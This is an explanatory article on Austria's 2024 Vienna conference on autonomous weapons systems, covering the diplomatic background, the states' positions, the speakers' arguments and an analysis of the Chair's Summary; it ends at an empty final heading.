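# The 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapons, "Humanity at the Crossroads"

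## Why Austria called the conference: from the Geneva talks to April 2024

On 29 and 30 April 2024, Austria's Foreign Ministry hosted a conference in the Hofburg, the former imperial palace in Vienna, under the title "Humanity at the Crossroads: Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Challenge of Regulation". It dealt with weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, and with whether states should make new law for them. More than 1,000 people attended, including delegates from 144 states, and Austria described it as the largest gathering on the subject so far. Participants did not negotiate a treaty or a declaration, but the Austrian chair issued a summary of the discussions, which went to the UN Secretary-General as material for a report on the subject.

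### Autonomous weapons and human control

States have not agreed on a legal definition of an autonomous weapons system (AWS). In a submission to the Secretary-General after the conference, Austria described such weapons as systems that, once activated, select targets and apply force without further human intervention. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, fits that description. Its operators launch it towards an area without picking the particular radar it will destroy. It then circles, searches for radar signals and dives on an emitter of a type stored in its memory.

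Whether automatic missile defences are autonomous weapons is disputed. In automatic mode, a ship's gun such as the American Phalanx can detect an incoming missile, track it and fire before a sailor could approve the shot. Such a gun is an autonomous weapon under Austria's wording, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, counts such air defences among the autonomous weapons already in service. Others call them merely automatic because they react in a fixed way to a narrow class of objects, and would reserve "autonomous" for machines with more latitude.

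States also disagree about the name. The Geneva talks and the titles of UN resolutions refer to "lethal" autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Austria wants to drop "lethal" because international humanitarian law, the law on the conduct of war, protects civilians from injury as well as death. China and Israel want to keep it. In the UN's verbatim record, *First Committee, 28th meeting* (2023), Israel's delegate warned that a discussion not limited to lethal systems would become too broad to make progress.

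Austria proposes a two-tier law that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate all the others. It would prohibit systems whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control. It would also prohibit systems that select and attack persons in a manner that violates human dignity, the principles of humanity or the dictates of public conscience. The ICRC recommends a ban on all autonomous weapons that target people, as Acheson and Pytlak reported in *Austria's conference on autonomous weapons offers bold support for a ban* (2021), but a government could read Austria's wording as permitting some of them. Egypt also supports two tiers, but it would prohibit "fully autonomous" weapons and regulate other military uses of AI. Many states thus agree on the structure of a treaty but disagree about which weapons it would forbid, or have not yet said. A gun that shoots down missiles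 would probably remain legal under any of these versions, subject to rules on its use.

The standard for weapons that remain legal is meaningful human control, for which Austria sets out conditions. The people who use a weapon need a functional understanding of how it works and must adequately assess the context in which they use it. On that basis, they may have to limit its operating time, area, number of attacks and types of target. For the Harpy, commanders would have to know which signals trigger an attack, find out whether any civilian radar nearby emits similar ones, and confine the search to a set zone and number of hours. Operators must also be able to judge a weapon's foreseeable effects on legal and moral grounds. States would have to keep reviewing a system as it changes, including through machine learning and new data.

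None of this requires a person to approve each strike, and people disagree about whether it is enough. The members of the Austrian Parliament who called for a treaty in 2024 accepted either a framework of limits set beforehand or an effective power to intervene when necessary. Colonel Markus Reisner of the Austrian Armed Forces had argued in 2021 that software must let humans intervene at any time. But an enemy can jam the link a human would use to intervene, and limits set before launch are of little use if civilians move into the zone an hour later.

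### The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty of general provisions, with separate protocols that prohibit or restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. It had 126 states parties at the time of the Vienna conference and has 128 in 2026. Its parties began to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016. The group is somewhat more open than its name suggests. Brazil, which presided over it in 2022 and 2023, told the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, that in practice the group works as an open-ended forum in which observer states, the ICRC and non-governmental organisations take an active part.

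A new protocol would require several decisions. The group agrees on a report, the annual meeting of the parties considers it and sets the group's next mandate, and the parties would then have to authorise negotiations and adopt the resulting text. They decide by consensus, which means that no party formally objects, so one government can block a result at any of these points. It can also object early, to a mandate or to a sentence in a report, and keep a proposal from becoming a draft treaty. Andreas Bilgeri, an Austrian diplomat who takes part in the talks, names the consensus rule in Ethik und Militär's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) as a main reason why the parties have not adopted a protocol.

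The rule also has a serious defence. Russia's delegate pointed out in 2023 that all the key states doing research on these weapons take part in the group, and Israel's delegate argued that the CCW's results have the greatest practical effect because the forum balances military and humanitarian considerations. If the states building autonomous weapons never accepted a set of rules, those rules might mostly restrain states that were not going to build them.

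By 2024 the group had produced few rules. In 2019 it endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. Two weeks before the conference, Anja Dahlmann of Germany's Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy told a webinar that she saw little progress towards binding rules since 2019 and little reason to expect any. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) summarised the webinar in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2024). In 2023 the group agreed that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Japan welcomed this as meaningful, though it added little to existing law.

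In November 2023 the parties gave the group a new mandate to formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group was to finish preferably before the end of 2025 and submit the result to the convention's review conference in 2026. The mandate was more specific than one to discuss the subject, but it did not extend to negotiating a treaty. Earlier that month, the United States and Australia had both told the First Committee that it was too early to negotiate a binding instrument.

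### Austria's earlier conferences

Austria had dealt with blocked forums before and had a method for doing so, which was part of what supporters call humanitarian disarmament. This approach bases weapons law on the harm weapons do to people, and often relies on coalitions of willing states and civil society organisations.

The best-known case is the Vienna conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons in December 2014, which followed meetings in Norway and Mexico. Delegates from 158 states heard evidence on what nuclear explosions do to health, climate and food supply. Austria issued a chair's summary and, in its own name, a pledge to work to close what it regarded as a gap in the law on prohibiting and eliminating these weapons. It invited other governments to join the pledge, and 127 did. A majority in the General Assembly opened negotiations, and in July 2017 122 states voted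 to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined it.

When a chair speaks only for one government, the chair's text doesn't need other states' consent, so they cannot block it. But the text commits no other state until that state chooses to endorse it. The chair of an Austrian conference on nuclear weapons in June 2022, for example, presented the summary "in a purely national capacity", according to the text that Pressenza (2022) published.

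On 1 and 2 October 2019 Austria hosted 133 states in Vienna for a conference on protecting civilians in urban warfare, which focused on the use of bombs, shells and rockets in towns. The organisers arranged five expert panels and discouraged prepared statements, which put some delegates off at first but led to more discussion, according to Reaching Critical Will's *States commit to take political action on explosive weapons at Vienna conference*. The United States objected to stigmatising a type of weapon and argued that explosive weapons can protect civilians. France worried about creating "sanctuary" cities. Even so, INEW, the campaign network on explosive weapons, counted about 80 countries that had by then voiced support for a political declaration (*Vienna Conference marks turning point*, 2019). Ireland took over the drafting and hoped to finish in spring 2020, but states did not endorse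 the declaration until November 2022, in Dublin. More than 80 did so, including the United States and France.

The third precedent was an online conference on autonomous weapons themselves, on 15 and 16 September 2021. According to Acheson and Pytlak, panels of lawyers, soldiers, technology workers and campaigners discussed how to preserve human control, and Austrian foreign minister Alexander Schallenberg hoped for a first step in a longer process towards a treaty. But Austria had not yet separated its project from the CCW. The conference's stated purpose was to contribute to the CCW's expert group in Geneva, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, urged states to redouble their efforts there.

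The cases follow a common sequence. Experts present evidence of harm, the chair draws conclusions in a text that needs no agreement, Austria or a partner gathers endorsements, and the matter then moves to a forum where a few states cannot stop it. That forum was the General Assembly for nuclear weapons and a separate Irish-led process for explosive weapons. The 2021 conference went through only the early part of the sequence. The nuclear treaty is binding, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it, while several major military powers have endorsed the non-binding declaration on explosive weapons. Austria wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons while a specialised UN-linked body was already working on the subject. That made it easy for opponents to accuse Austria of creating a rival process, a dispute that returned in Vienna.

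People have long argued about whether a treaty does any good without the main military powers. States negotiated the treaties on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) outside the CCW. On 1 November 2023 the First Committee voted 161 to 1, with 16 abstentions, for the annual resolution supporting the mine treaty, and 139 to 1, with 35 abstentions, for the one supporting the cluster munitions treaty. Russia cast the only vote against each resolution, and the United States, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Korea abstained on both. Yet the United Nations record of that day also contains evidence of restraint by states outside the treaties. India observes a moratorium on exporting landmines, and South Korea buys only cluster munitions that deactivate themselves and fail less than 1 per cent of the time. It is less clear how much of this restraint the treaties caused, since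 Singapore announced its first moratorium on landmine exports in May 1996, before the mine treaty existed.

### The run-up, October 2022 to April 2024

Supporters of the declaration on explosive weapons had come to Vienna in 2019 with regional communiqués from Africa and Latin America, a joint statement by 50 governments in the First Committee, and a joint appeal by the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC. Over eighteen months, supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons gathered nearly the same set of statements.

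Austria delivered a joint statement in the First Committee in October 2022 on behalf of 70 states. Regional meetings followed. Costa Rica hosted Latin American and Caribbean governments on 23 and 24 February 2023, and 33 states issued the Belén Communiqué, calling for "the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument" (quoted in UNA-UK's *33 states call for urgent negotiation of new international law*). In *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty*, the campaign group Article 36 thought the text important partly because it normalised political work outside the CCW. The text also drew in Caribbean states that have no seat in the Geneva talks.

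Luxembourg held a conference on 25 and 26 April 2023 that was not tied to one region and produced no comparable call by governments. Trinidad and Tobago hosted the Caribbean states on 5 and 6 September. The ICRC urged them to agree on a strong regional declaration in favour of new law, and the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) adopted one. The Philippines hosted Indo-Pacific states in Manila on 13 and 14 December 2023 for discussion rather than a common declaration. At the last of the five meetings, held in Sierra Leone on 17 and 18 April 2024, West African states adopted the Freetown Communiqué and called for a binding treaty. The Vienna conference opened less than two weeks later.

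On 5 October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric jointly appealed to states to negotiate a binding instrument with clear prohibitions and restrictions and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026", according to UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*. Austria adopted 2026 as its own target and argued that any further delay would weaken a treaty's effect. South Korea, without naming the appeal, told the First Committee that an arbitrary deadline would not help. In August 2026, Guterres and Spoljaric were still asking for negotiations to begin, as The Irish Times reported in *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

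Six days after the appeal, Austria submitted the first draft resolution on autonomous weapons to the First Committee. It had 27 initial sponsors, including the hosts of all five regional conferences, and 16 more joined later, according to the United Nations catalogue. No permanent member of the Security Council sponsored it. The committee adopted the draft on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against.

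Resolution 78/241, published as the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), was modest and contained neither a call for negotiations nor the 2026 date. In it, the Assembly stressed the urgent need to address the concerns these weapons raise, "in particular" through the expert group in Geneva. It asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, invite contributions from the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry, and report to its next session. It also put the subject on its agenda for 2024. The Stop Killer Robots coalition, in *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), welcomed the resolution as a step forward but regretted that it did not call for negotiations.

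Opponents objected mainly to the forum. Russia called the expert group the best and only place to discuss the subject and accused the sponsors of undermining it. It also objected to the substance, arguing that autonomous weapons can make fewer errors than human operators, that existing law suffices, and that there should be neither a treaty nor a moratorium. India said a parallel process would duplicate effort and objected to language states had not agreed on, such as references to regional stability. Among those that abstained, China feared damage to the Geneva talks and complained that the draft did not clearly distinguish lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) from autonomous weapons systems in general (AWS), although it supports a treaty against fully autonomous weapons once conditions are right. Iran said the text lacked a clear definition and should not address human rights. Türkiye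 also pointed to the lack of a definition, and both it and Israel considered existing humanitarian law sufficient.

In the votes on individual paragraphs, no state, not even Russia, voted against the request for the Secretary-General's report. But Russia, Belarus and Mali voted against the paragraphs that invited outside organisations to contribute and kept the subject on the Assembly's agenda. Their main objection, then, was to a wider and continuing debate in New York.

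A vote in favour did not mean support for a treaty either. The United States voted yes because a report could help the expert group, but said in the same statement that it would not support a parallel process. Brazil's delegate gave perhaps the fairest account of the division, saying that states that expect technology to advance faster than diplomacy want to move directly to binding law, while states that aim to develop the weapons want to understand the possibilities before they accept restrictions.

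The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, according to the United Nations voting record. Niger had moved from opposing it to abstaining. The number in favour fell mainly because 26 members did not vote.

The Austrian government had cross-party support at home. On 28 February 2024, members of all five parties in the National Council, the lower house of parliament, tabled a motion that the house adopted unanimously on 17 April. In the motion, *Einsatz für eine internationale Regulierung von tödlichen autonomen Waffensystemen* (Austrian Parliament, 2024), members asked the government to keep pressing for a binding instrument with clear prohibitions. They also addressed the use of AI in nuclear weapons systems. The title includes the word "tödlich" (lethal), which the Foreign Ministry was trying to get rid of abroad. During the debate, a Social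 Democrat recalled that the house had passed a unanimous motion on the subject in 2021 and that there had been very little progress since (Austrian Parliament, 2024).

On 19 and 20 March 2024, the US State Department gathered about 150 participants at the University of Maryland. They came from nearly all of the 52 countries that had signed the US political declaration on military AI, a set of voluntary commitments. *Diplomatic Debate Over Autonomous Weapons Heats Up* (Klare, 2024) presents the American and Austrian conferences as rival efforts, the first for voluntary restraint and the second for binding law. Austria, however, described the American initiative as complementary.

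The official announcement said the Vienna conference aimed to raise awareness of the legal, moral, ethical and security problems of autonomous weapons and to build momentum for an international legal and normative framework. At the VCDNP webinar on 16 April, Alexander Kmentt, the Foreign Ministry's director for disarmament, said Austria wanted to create pressure for new rules and to hold a broader discussion than the expert group's mandate allowed, with more states and more of civil society. The conference would produce only a chair's summary, with no negotiated outcome. Kmentt also told Klare that it should supply expert input for the Secretary-General's report and prompt governments to submit their own views.

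## The two days in Vienna: speakers, arguments and disagreements

Austria's final count was over 1,000 participants and 144 states. Earlier reports gave lower numbers. Computer Weekly's *Global majority united on multilateral regulation of AI weapons* reported more than 900 representatives from 140 countries, and a week later Vindobona's *Vienna Conference Ended with Call for Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) reported more than 900 from 142. People probably kept registering after journalists received their first figures.

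Attending did not commit a government to anything, and most delegations did not make a statement. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists 56 that did, including all five permanent members of the Security Council but not India or Israel. Of the four states that had voted against the General Assembly's resolution in December 2023, only Russia spoke. The speeches were therefore probably a somewhat friendlier sample of opinion than the First Committee's debate.

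The conference's provisional programme, *Humanity at the Crossroads* (2024), reserved the first morning for ministers and other prominent guests. Four expert panels took up that afternoon and the next morning, leaving two and a half hours on the last afternoon for statements from 56 delegations and six campaign groups. If the sessions kept to time, each speaker had about two and a half minutes, which was enough to state a position but hardly enough to argue for it.

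### Ministers and the keynote

Foreign minister Alexander Schallenberg opened the conference with a speech that Weiss quotes at length in *At the Crossroads*. In much of it, he asked how to avoid ceding life-and-death decisions to machines, deal with algorithms prone to mistakes and bias, stop an arms race, and keep the technology from terrorists. Monsignor Giuseppe Francone spoke for the Holy See, and the conference also featured a message from Pope Francis, according to Human Rights Watch's *Resounding Support for a ‘Killer Robots’ Treaty* (2024).

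The keynote speaker was Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor who co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. According to Voice of Nigeria's *Austria Urges Global Action on AI Weapons*, he pointed to the errors of civilian systems, including one that mistook a referee's bald head for a football and self-driving cars that killed pedestrians because they could not recognise jaywalking. A similar error in a weapon could start a war by accident. But Tallinn did not think better weapons were the answer, because, as DailyAI quoted him arguing, weapons able to distinguish perfectly between people would make it much easier to carry out genocide or to kill people with particular characteristics.

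The argument about errors applies to every autonomous weapon, but engineers can reduce errors, and Russia had already argued that machines make fewer of them than soldiers do. Better technology would not answer the argument about selective killing, but that argument only concerns weapons that target people, so it is not a reason to forbid the Harpy, which attacks radars.

Humanitarian law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. On the first high-level panel, Spoljaric (2024), in *Statement by ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric*, asked how users of an autonomous weapon could judge that if they did not know exactly what, where or when it would strike. The ICRC therefore wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, as well as on those that target people. But how serious the problem is depends on the limits a commander sets.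 A Harpy's operators don't know which radar it will hit either, but there is little uncertainty if it flies briefly over a small zone with few emitters.

Eivind Vad Petersson, a state secretary in Norway's foreign ministry, agreed that existing law applies and is not an "empty room". Computer Weekly reported that Petersson still wanted a binding instrument to clarify how it applies, and another to ban weapons that operate outside any human control. Petersson also made an argument aimed at soldiers, saying that forces that break humanitarian law fight less effectively and that the war in Gaza had shown this.

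Speakers and reporters often mentioned Gaza and Ukraine, although the two wars were better evidence of where armies were heading than of autonomous weapons already in use. *AI takes center stage in target selection and strikes in Ukraine* (Tirone, 2024) mentioned +972 Magazine's report that month on Lavender, an AI program that Israel allegedly used to identify people to kill. Israel disputed the report. Software that only suggests targets is not an autonomous weapon in Austria's sense, because a person still orders the strike. Some drones in Ukraine could find their way to a target after jamming had cut the link to the operator. These are closer to autonomous weapons, but a drone has not selected its target if the operator picked it beforehand. Spoljaric told the conference that allegations of autonomous weapons in current conflicts were difficult to verify.

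The second high-level panel was about how to move forward. Timothy Musa Kabba, the foreign minister of Sierra Leone, argued that multilateralism could not work without reform of the Security Council, which its five permanent members dominate. He also explained why African governments distrust new technology from elsewhere, with examples from the steamboats of the slave trade to the dumping of nuclear waste on African shores.

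### The expert panels

An Austrian official and an official from another government moderated each expert panel. Three of the other governments, Sierra Leone, the Philippines and Costa Rica, had hosted regional conferences. The fourth was the Netherlands, whose disarmament ambassador was then chairing the expert group in Geneva.

The panel on law discussed the role of people in the use of force and how to hold them accountable. According to The Decoder's *Experts call for swift action against autonomous weapons in "Oppenheimer moment"*, Richard Moyes, the director of Article 36, argued that people can predict what a weapon will do only if they understand the technology, the context and how the two interact. An officer who knows a weapon's software thoroughly may still be unable to predict what the weapon will do in a town full of objects its designers never tested it on. Article 36's *Vienna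 Conference* reports that Moyes wanted rules that require people to understand both the technology and the context, and that limit how forces use the weapons. He also wanted states to prohibit any system that nobody can use in compliance with those rules.

Governments that oppose new law could reply that they already review new weapons for legality. Moyes told a side event that such reviews would be key tools under a treaty but are not enough by themselves. Andreas Bilgeri, the Austrian diplomat who co-moderated the law panel, asked in Ethik und Militär how a state can review a system that is still developing. A weapon that keeps learning after its approval may no longer be the system that the reviewers approved.

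The organisers asked the ethics panel about bias in algorithms and about processing people as data to decide whether to use force against them. These objections differ, because better training data might correct a bias against some group but would not satisfy someone who thinks that no person should die because a sensor matched a pattern. Minor (2024) pressed this point on governments later that day in *Remarks to Vienna conference on autonomous weapons and the challenge of regulation*. Speaking for Article 36, Minor invited states that had voiced concerns about ethics and bias to recognise weapons that target people as the most fundamental problem, and to ban them specifically. People who think that only the number of wrongful deaths matters will not be persuaded, but Bilgeri rejects that utilitarian view outright.

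The panels on the shape of conflict and on human-technology relations dealt largely with security, and their briefs covered the direction of the technology, the danger of an arms race, a lower threshold for war and the spread of weapons to armed groups. Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*, reported that numerous experts at the conference warned of unauthorised attacks on civilians and unintended escalation. Alexander Kmentt, Austria's disarmament director and a co-moderator of the last panel, asked in an interview with Weiss what role people should have once machines learn and communicate with each other. If two opposing systems react to each other within seconds, one error could lead to an exchange of fire before either commander understands what happened.

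### The "Oppenheimer moment"

The most widely quoted phrase from Vienna was Schallenberg's statement that "this is the 'Oppenheimer moment' of our generation". J. Robert Oppenheimer helped to invent the atomic bomb. Kmentt told Weiss that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Oppenheimer, Einstein and others warned of what nuclear weapons would mean and pushed for regulation. He said that AI experts are now issuing similar warnings, again at a time when geopolitics makes agreement very difficult, and that governments should not miss the chance to act preventively. Bilgeri also understood the phrase as an appeal to political leaders' responsibility.

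The comparison is awkward as a claim about timing and works best as a warning about a missed opportunity. By Kmentt's own account, the scientists spoke up after two cities had been destroyed, and they did not get the controls they wanted. *We Cannot Cede Control of Weapons to Artificial Intelligence*, a Scientific American opinion piece by a reporter who covered the meetings, concludes that decades of nuclear danger followed and that most people alive today are unlikely ever to know a world without the bomb.

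It is also unclear how much governments could still prevent. AFP's *Vienna conference urges regulation of AI weapons* (2024) described most autonomous weapons as ideas or prototypes. Human Rights Watch, which favours a treaty, acknowledged that some had existed for years, but within narrow limits on their type, operating time and area. In 2024, governments could still prevent the removal of those limits.

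The comparison fails more seriously on how the weapons spread. Only a few states could build an atomic bomb, and they needed rare materials and large plants that others could watch. Costa Rica's foreign minister, Arnoldo André Tinoco, said in Vienna that students with a 3-D printer and basic programming knowledge could now make drones capable of causing widespread casualties. Kmentt told Tirone that classical arms control does not work for autonomous weapons because they combine technologies with both civilian and military uses. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot easily tell from the outside whether a drone's software needs an operator's approval to attack. This difficulty is a reason to regulate how forces use the weapons, as the two-tier proposals mostly do, but it also makes violations harder to detect.

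In terms of responsibility, the comparison with Oppenheimer fits Tallinn better than the politicians in the hall. Oppenheimer had helped build the weapon he warned about, and Tallinn was an early investor in the AI company DeepMind. Tallinn told the conference that Silicon Valley's incentives might not match everyone else's interests.

Kmentt sounded less sure of a breakthrough than the slogan suggested. Tirone understood him to mean that countries might have to muddle through for now with export controls and existing humanitarian law instead of a grand new treaty. Kmentt told Weiss that the challenge was to move from discussion to negotiation, and cited the Secretary-General's target of 2026. The two remarks are compatible if he was aiming for a treaty but expected countries to muddle through. In its later submission to the Secretary-General, Austria wrote only that this "could be" the Oppenheimer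 moment.

### The campaigners

Civil society groups met the day before the conference for a forum called "Action at the Crossroads". Article 36 dated it to 28 April, and Silicon UK placed it at the Palais Wertheim on that Sunday, but Reaching Critical Will's *2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page from before the event, announced it for 27 April. The Stop Killer Robots coalition, the Austrian Red Cross and the Dutch peace organisation PAX organised the panels, discussions and art in partnership with the Austrian government.

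The Stop Killer Robots coalition brought 60 campaigners to the conference, according to its *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law*. It asked states to negotiate a binding treaty through a transparent and inclusive process. Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the coalition, urged governments to tell the Secretary-General that they supported negotiations, and argued that codes of conduct and political declarations would only pave the way for automated killing. Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, sat on the first expert panel, and the organisation delivered a statement on the second day.

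Moyes and Minor wanted a treaty to prohibit two kinds of weapons, those that people cannot meaningfully control and those that target people. The ban on targeting people, like the ICRC's, goes further than Austria's proposal. Moyes told Weiss that nobody was drafting treaty text yet and that the conference served to build confidence among the partners that a treaty was possible.

### What governments wanted

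Klare divided the governments in Vienna into two camps. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Egypt, Germany, Mexico, New Zealand, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa and Switzerland supported negotiating a treaty, preferably through the General Assembly. Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States considered the CCW the most appropriate forum. The governments' written positions from the same year match the second list better than the first.

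The United States told the Secretary-General that it still saw the Geneva expert group as the best opportunity for progress. After governments submitted their views, Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* counted the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan among the countries that opposed a treaty or were undecided. The British government had also declined to adopt even a working definition of autonomous weapons, arguing that one would be "a gift to our adversaries".

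Russia and China both spoke in Vienna but are in neither of Klare's lists. In its submission, Russia called the CCW the format best suited to the subject, and it did not want a treaty from any forum. China's position is harder to classify. It had abstained on the Assembly's resolution but supported an eventual treaty, and the Arms Control Association listed it among the states that were opposed or undecided.

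Germany's place on the first list is the most doubtful. In a working paper for the CCW parties later in 2024, Germany (2024) called the expert group "the key international forum" and described its work as of utmost importance. Klare may be right that Germany supported a treaty, but it had not given up on the Geneva talks. New Zealand told the expert group that it endorsed the Vienna summary and wanted new prohibitions, and encouraged the other delegations to make concrete progress in the group, according to New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Brazil had presided over the group until 2023.

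Pakistan is among the supporters of a treaty, but it abstained on the resolutions supporting the mine and cluster munitions treaties. It may want binding rules on autonomous weapons and still be unwilling to accept them unless its rivals do too.

Klare's division into two camps combines the question of whether to have a treaty with the separate question of where to negotiate it. According to the United Nations (2024) summary of the expert group's August 2024 session, a number of delegations called for a sixth protocol to the CCW, which would be a binding treaty inside the Geneva framework. The governments on Klare's first list plausibly wanted a treaty, but some of them had not decided to leave the CCW to get one.

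### Geneva or New York

Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, argued on the second high-level panel that states should leave the CCW process and negotiate a new treaty in the General Assembly. He called the process a dead end because the consensus rule lets states such as Russia block any meaningful measure. Tallinn described the CCW as "completely paralysed". Catherine Connolly writes in *Advocating for a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, published in Ethik und Militär, that most states taking part in the Geneva discussions wanted to negotiate binding rules; if she is right, the membership as a whole was not the obstacle.

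Human Rights Watch had another reason to prefer the Assembly: every UN member has a seat there, and states could discuss human rights law, proliferation and regional stability, which the Geneva talks had largely neglected.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, defended it on the second day. His speech, *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*, was friendly to Austria but treated all the recent conferences as support for the work in Geneva. He admitted that the group could not work miracles, but said that its new mandate was more ambitious than earlier ones and that "the important actors" took part. According to IFSH's *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anja Dahlmann expected no success from the CCW but thought its debate was important for norms.

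In den Bosch's account of the group's March session also gave the critics some support. After years of talks, some delegations still insisted on a precise definition of the weapons, some would accept a general characterisation, and others thought the group needed neither. Aguirre regarded the demand for definitions as an excuse and pointed out that the treaty on biological weapons does without precise ones. That is a fair point about a treaty that bans a whole class of weapons, but a two-tier treaty has to separate forbidden systems from permitted ones, and a navy would want to know whether its missile defences were permitted.

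The more serious objection to the Assembly is that the United States, Russia and China could stay out of a treaty made there. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the second high-level panel that the main obstacles were the major powers' lack of political will, their mistrust of one another in multilateral talks, and disagreement over terms. A different voting rule would not remove any of these obstacles, but it would stop the major powers from blocking everyone else.

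Spoljaric answered that humanitarian treaties save lives even when some states never ratify them, because they influence government policy and the choices of arms manufacturers. Minor added that doing nothing would let the countries using the weapons set norms by their practice. Aguirre tried to reassure governments worried about their security that a treaty would not stop them from developing defences against autonomous weapons. But some of the best defences against fast drones may be autonomous, so the assurance depends on which autonomous systems the treaty allows.

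The absence of the major powers matters more for some weapons than for others. A treaty without them would do little, at least at first, to limit the most advanced systems in their arsenals. But if Tinoco was right that the technology has become cheap, dozens of smaller armies could soon buy or build autonomous drones, and a treaty that most governments joined would bind many of those armies. It would not bind terrorist groups, so member governments would also have to control exports and enforce the rules at home.

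## The Chair's Summary: what it says and who endorsed it

Alexander Kmentt read out the Chair's Summary at the end of the second day, according to Andreas Bilgeri in Ethik und Militär, and Reaching Critical Will lists no other speaker in the closing session. Klare, however, attributes the text to Alexander Schallenberg as chair of the conference, and quotes the minister as warning that the "preventative window" for action was closing, a sentence also in the Summary. The wording is Austria's in either case, and the two accounts are easy to reconcile. The text refers to a "Conference Chair" without naming anyone, so the minister could have been the chair and left the reading to an official.

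The document has almost no legal weight and binds nobody, including Austria. Delegates did not negotiate it, and near the beginning the chair describes its points as "exclusively" the chair's own and "without prejudice to the positions of States". The United Nations reprinted it in full under Austria's entry in the annex to the Secretary-General's July 2024 report, and the United Nations summary of the Geneva expert group's August session cites it in a footnote.

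### The argument

The summary is less than three pages long and begins with the dangers of autonomous weapons. Armed groups may acquire them, states may race to build them, and systems built for speed may leave no time for meaningful human control. The summary then lists sixteen points that the chair took from the expert panels and considered central to any future rules.

The first four points form one legal argument, close to the one Richard Moyes made on the law panel. Humanitarian law and human rights law are addressed to people, and a machine cannot take over their accountability. People are accountable for an attack because they made an informed, moral decision about it. That decision requires them to understand the weapon, the conditions in which they may use it and its likely effects. If nobody can adequately understand a system or confine it to a specific context, it is beyond human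 control and no one can use it lawfully.

Governments disagree about whether the law requires human control. Australia told the Secretary-General that humanitarian law does not expressly require it, according to Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024), a digest by researchers attached to the Stop Killer Robots coalition. Brazil argued that existing rules imply this requirement, such as those on distinguishing civilians from military targets and on proportionality.

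The expert group had a similar argument in 2024 about whether people must be able to explain a weapon's behaviour and trace it to someone responsible. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that the United States warned against confusing legal compliance with the practices needed to achieve it. Pakistan replied that these requirements have a basis in existing law, but that states had not had to think about them before. Australia is right about the text of the law, but its position does not answer Spoljaric's point in Vienna about weighing civilian harm without knowing what a weapon will strike. The Summary's argument is therefore convincing for unpredictable weapons, but less convincing as a reason to apply one standard of control to every system.

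The chair was more cautious about weapons that target people. The Summary describes the practice as "a most pressing ethical issue" but does not call for a ban. Article 36 quoted the phrase as "the most pressing ethical issue", which is stronger. The chair's caution was realistic given the disagreement among states. Palayer and Bruun report that New Zealand, Pakistan, Palestine and the ICRC were among those who wanted to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects, while Germany, Israel and the United Kingdom opposed such categorical limits. Automated Decision Research found that only 12 of the 58 submissions states and intergovernmental bodies sent to the Secretary-General mentioned a need to prohibit weapons that target people.

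The chair also warned that weapons designed to distinguish between groups of people would be prone to bias in their data and algorithms, which could lead to grave errors and fall hardest on people who are already marginalised. The text cites civilian laws on automated decisions that harm people without recourse to a human explanation as a precedent for new rules. These laws show that governments can regulate such decisions, but an explanation after the fact is much more useful to someone refused a loan than to someone killed in an attack, so rules for weapons would have to apply mainly before the weapons are used.

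The Summary mentions escalation between machines only briefly, alongside the risk that distance will make leaders readier to use force. A ban on unlawful weapons would do little about either risk. For example, two navies' autonomous systems could start a war even if each fired only at lawful military targets. Any protection would have to come from the rules for permitted weapons, which the Summary describes in almost no detail.

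The chair gave ethics a legal role by citing the Martens Clause, which has been part of treaties on the law of war since 1899. Under the clause, the principles of humanity and the public conscience protect people where no specific rule does. The chair took this to mean that the law can develop as society's concerns change. States contested that position in Geneva. According to Palayer and Bruun, they still disagreed fundamentally about whether new rules should rest on humanitarian law alone.

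### Convergence and commitment

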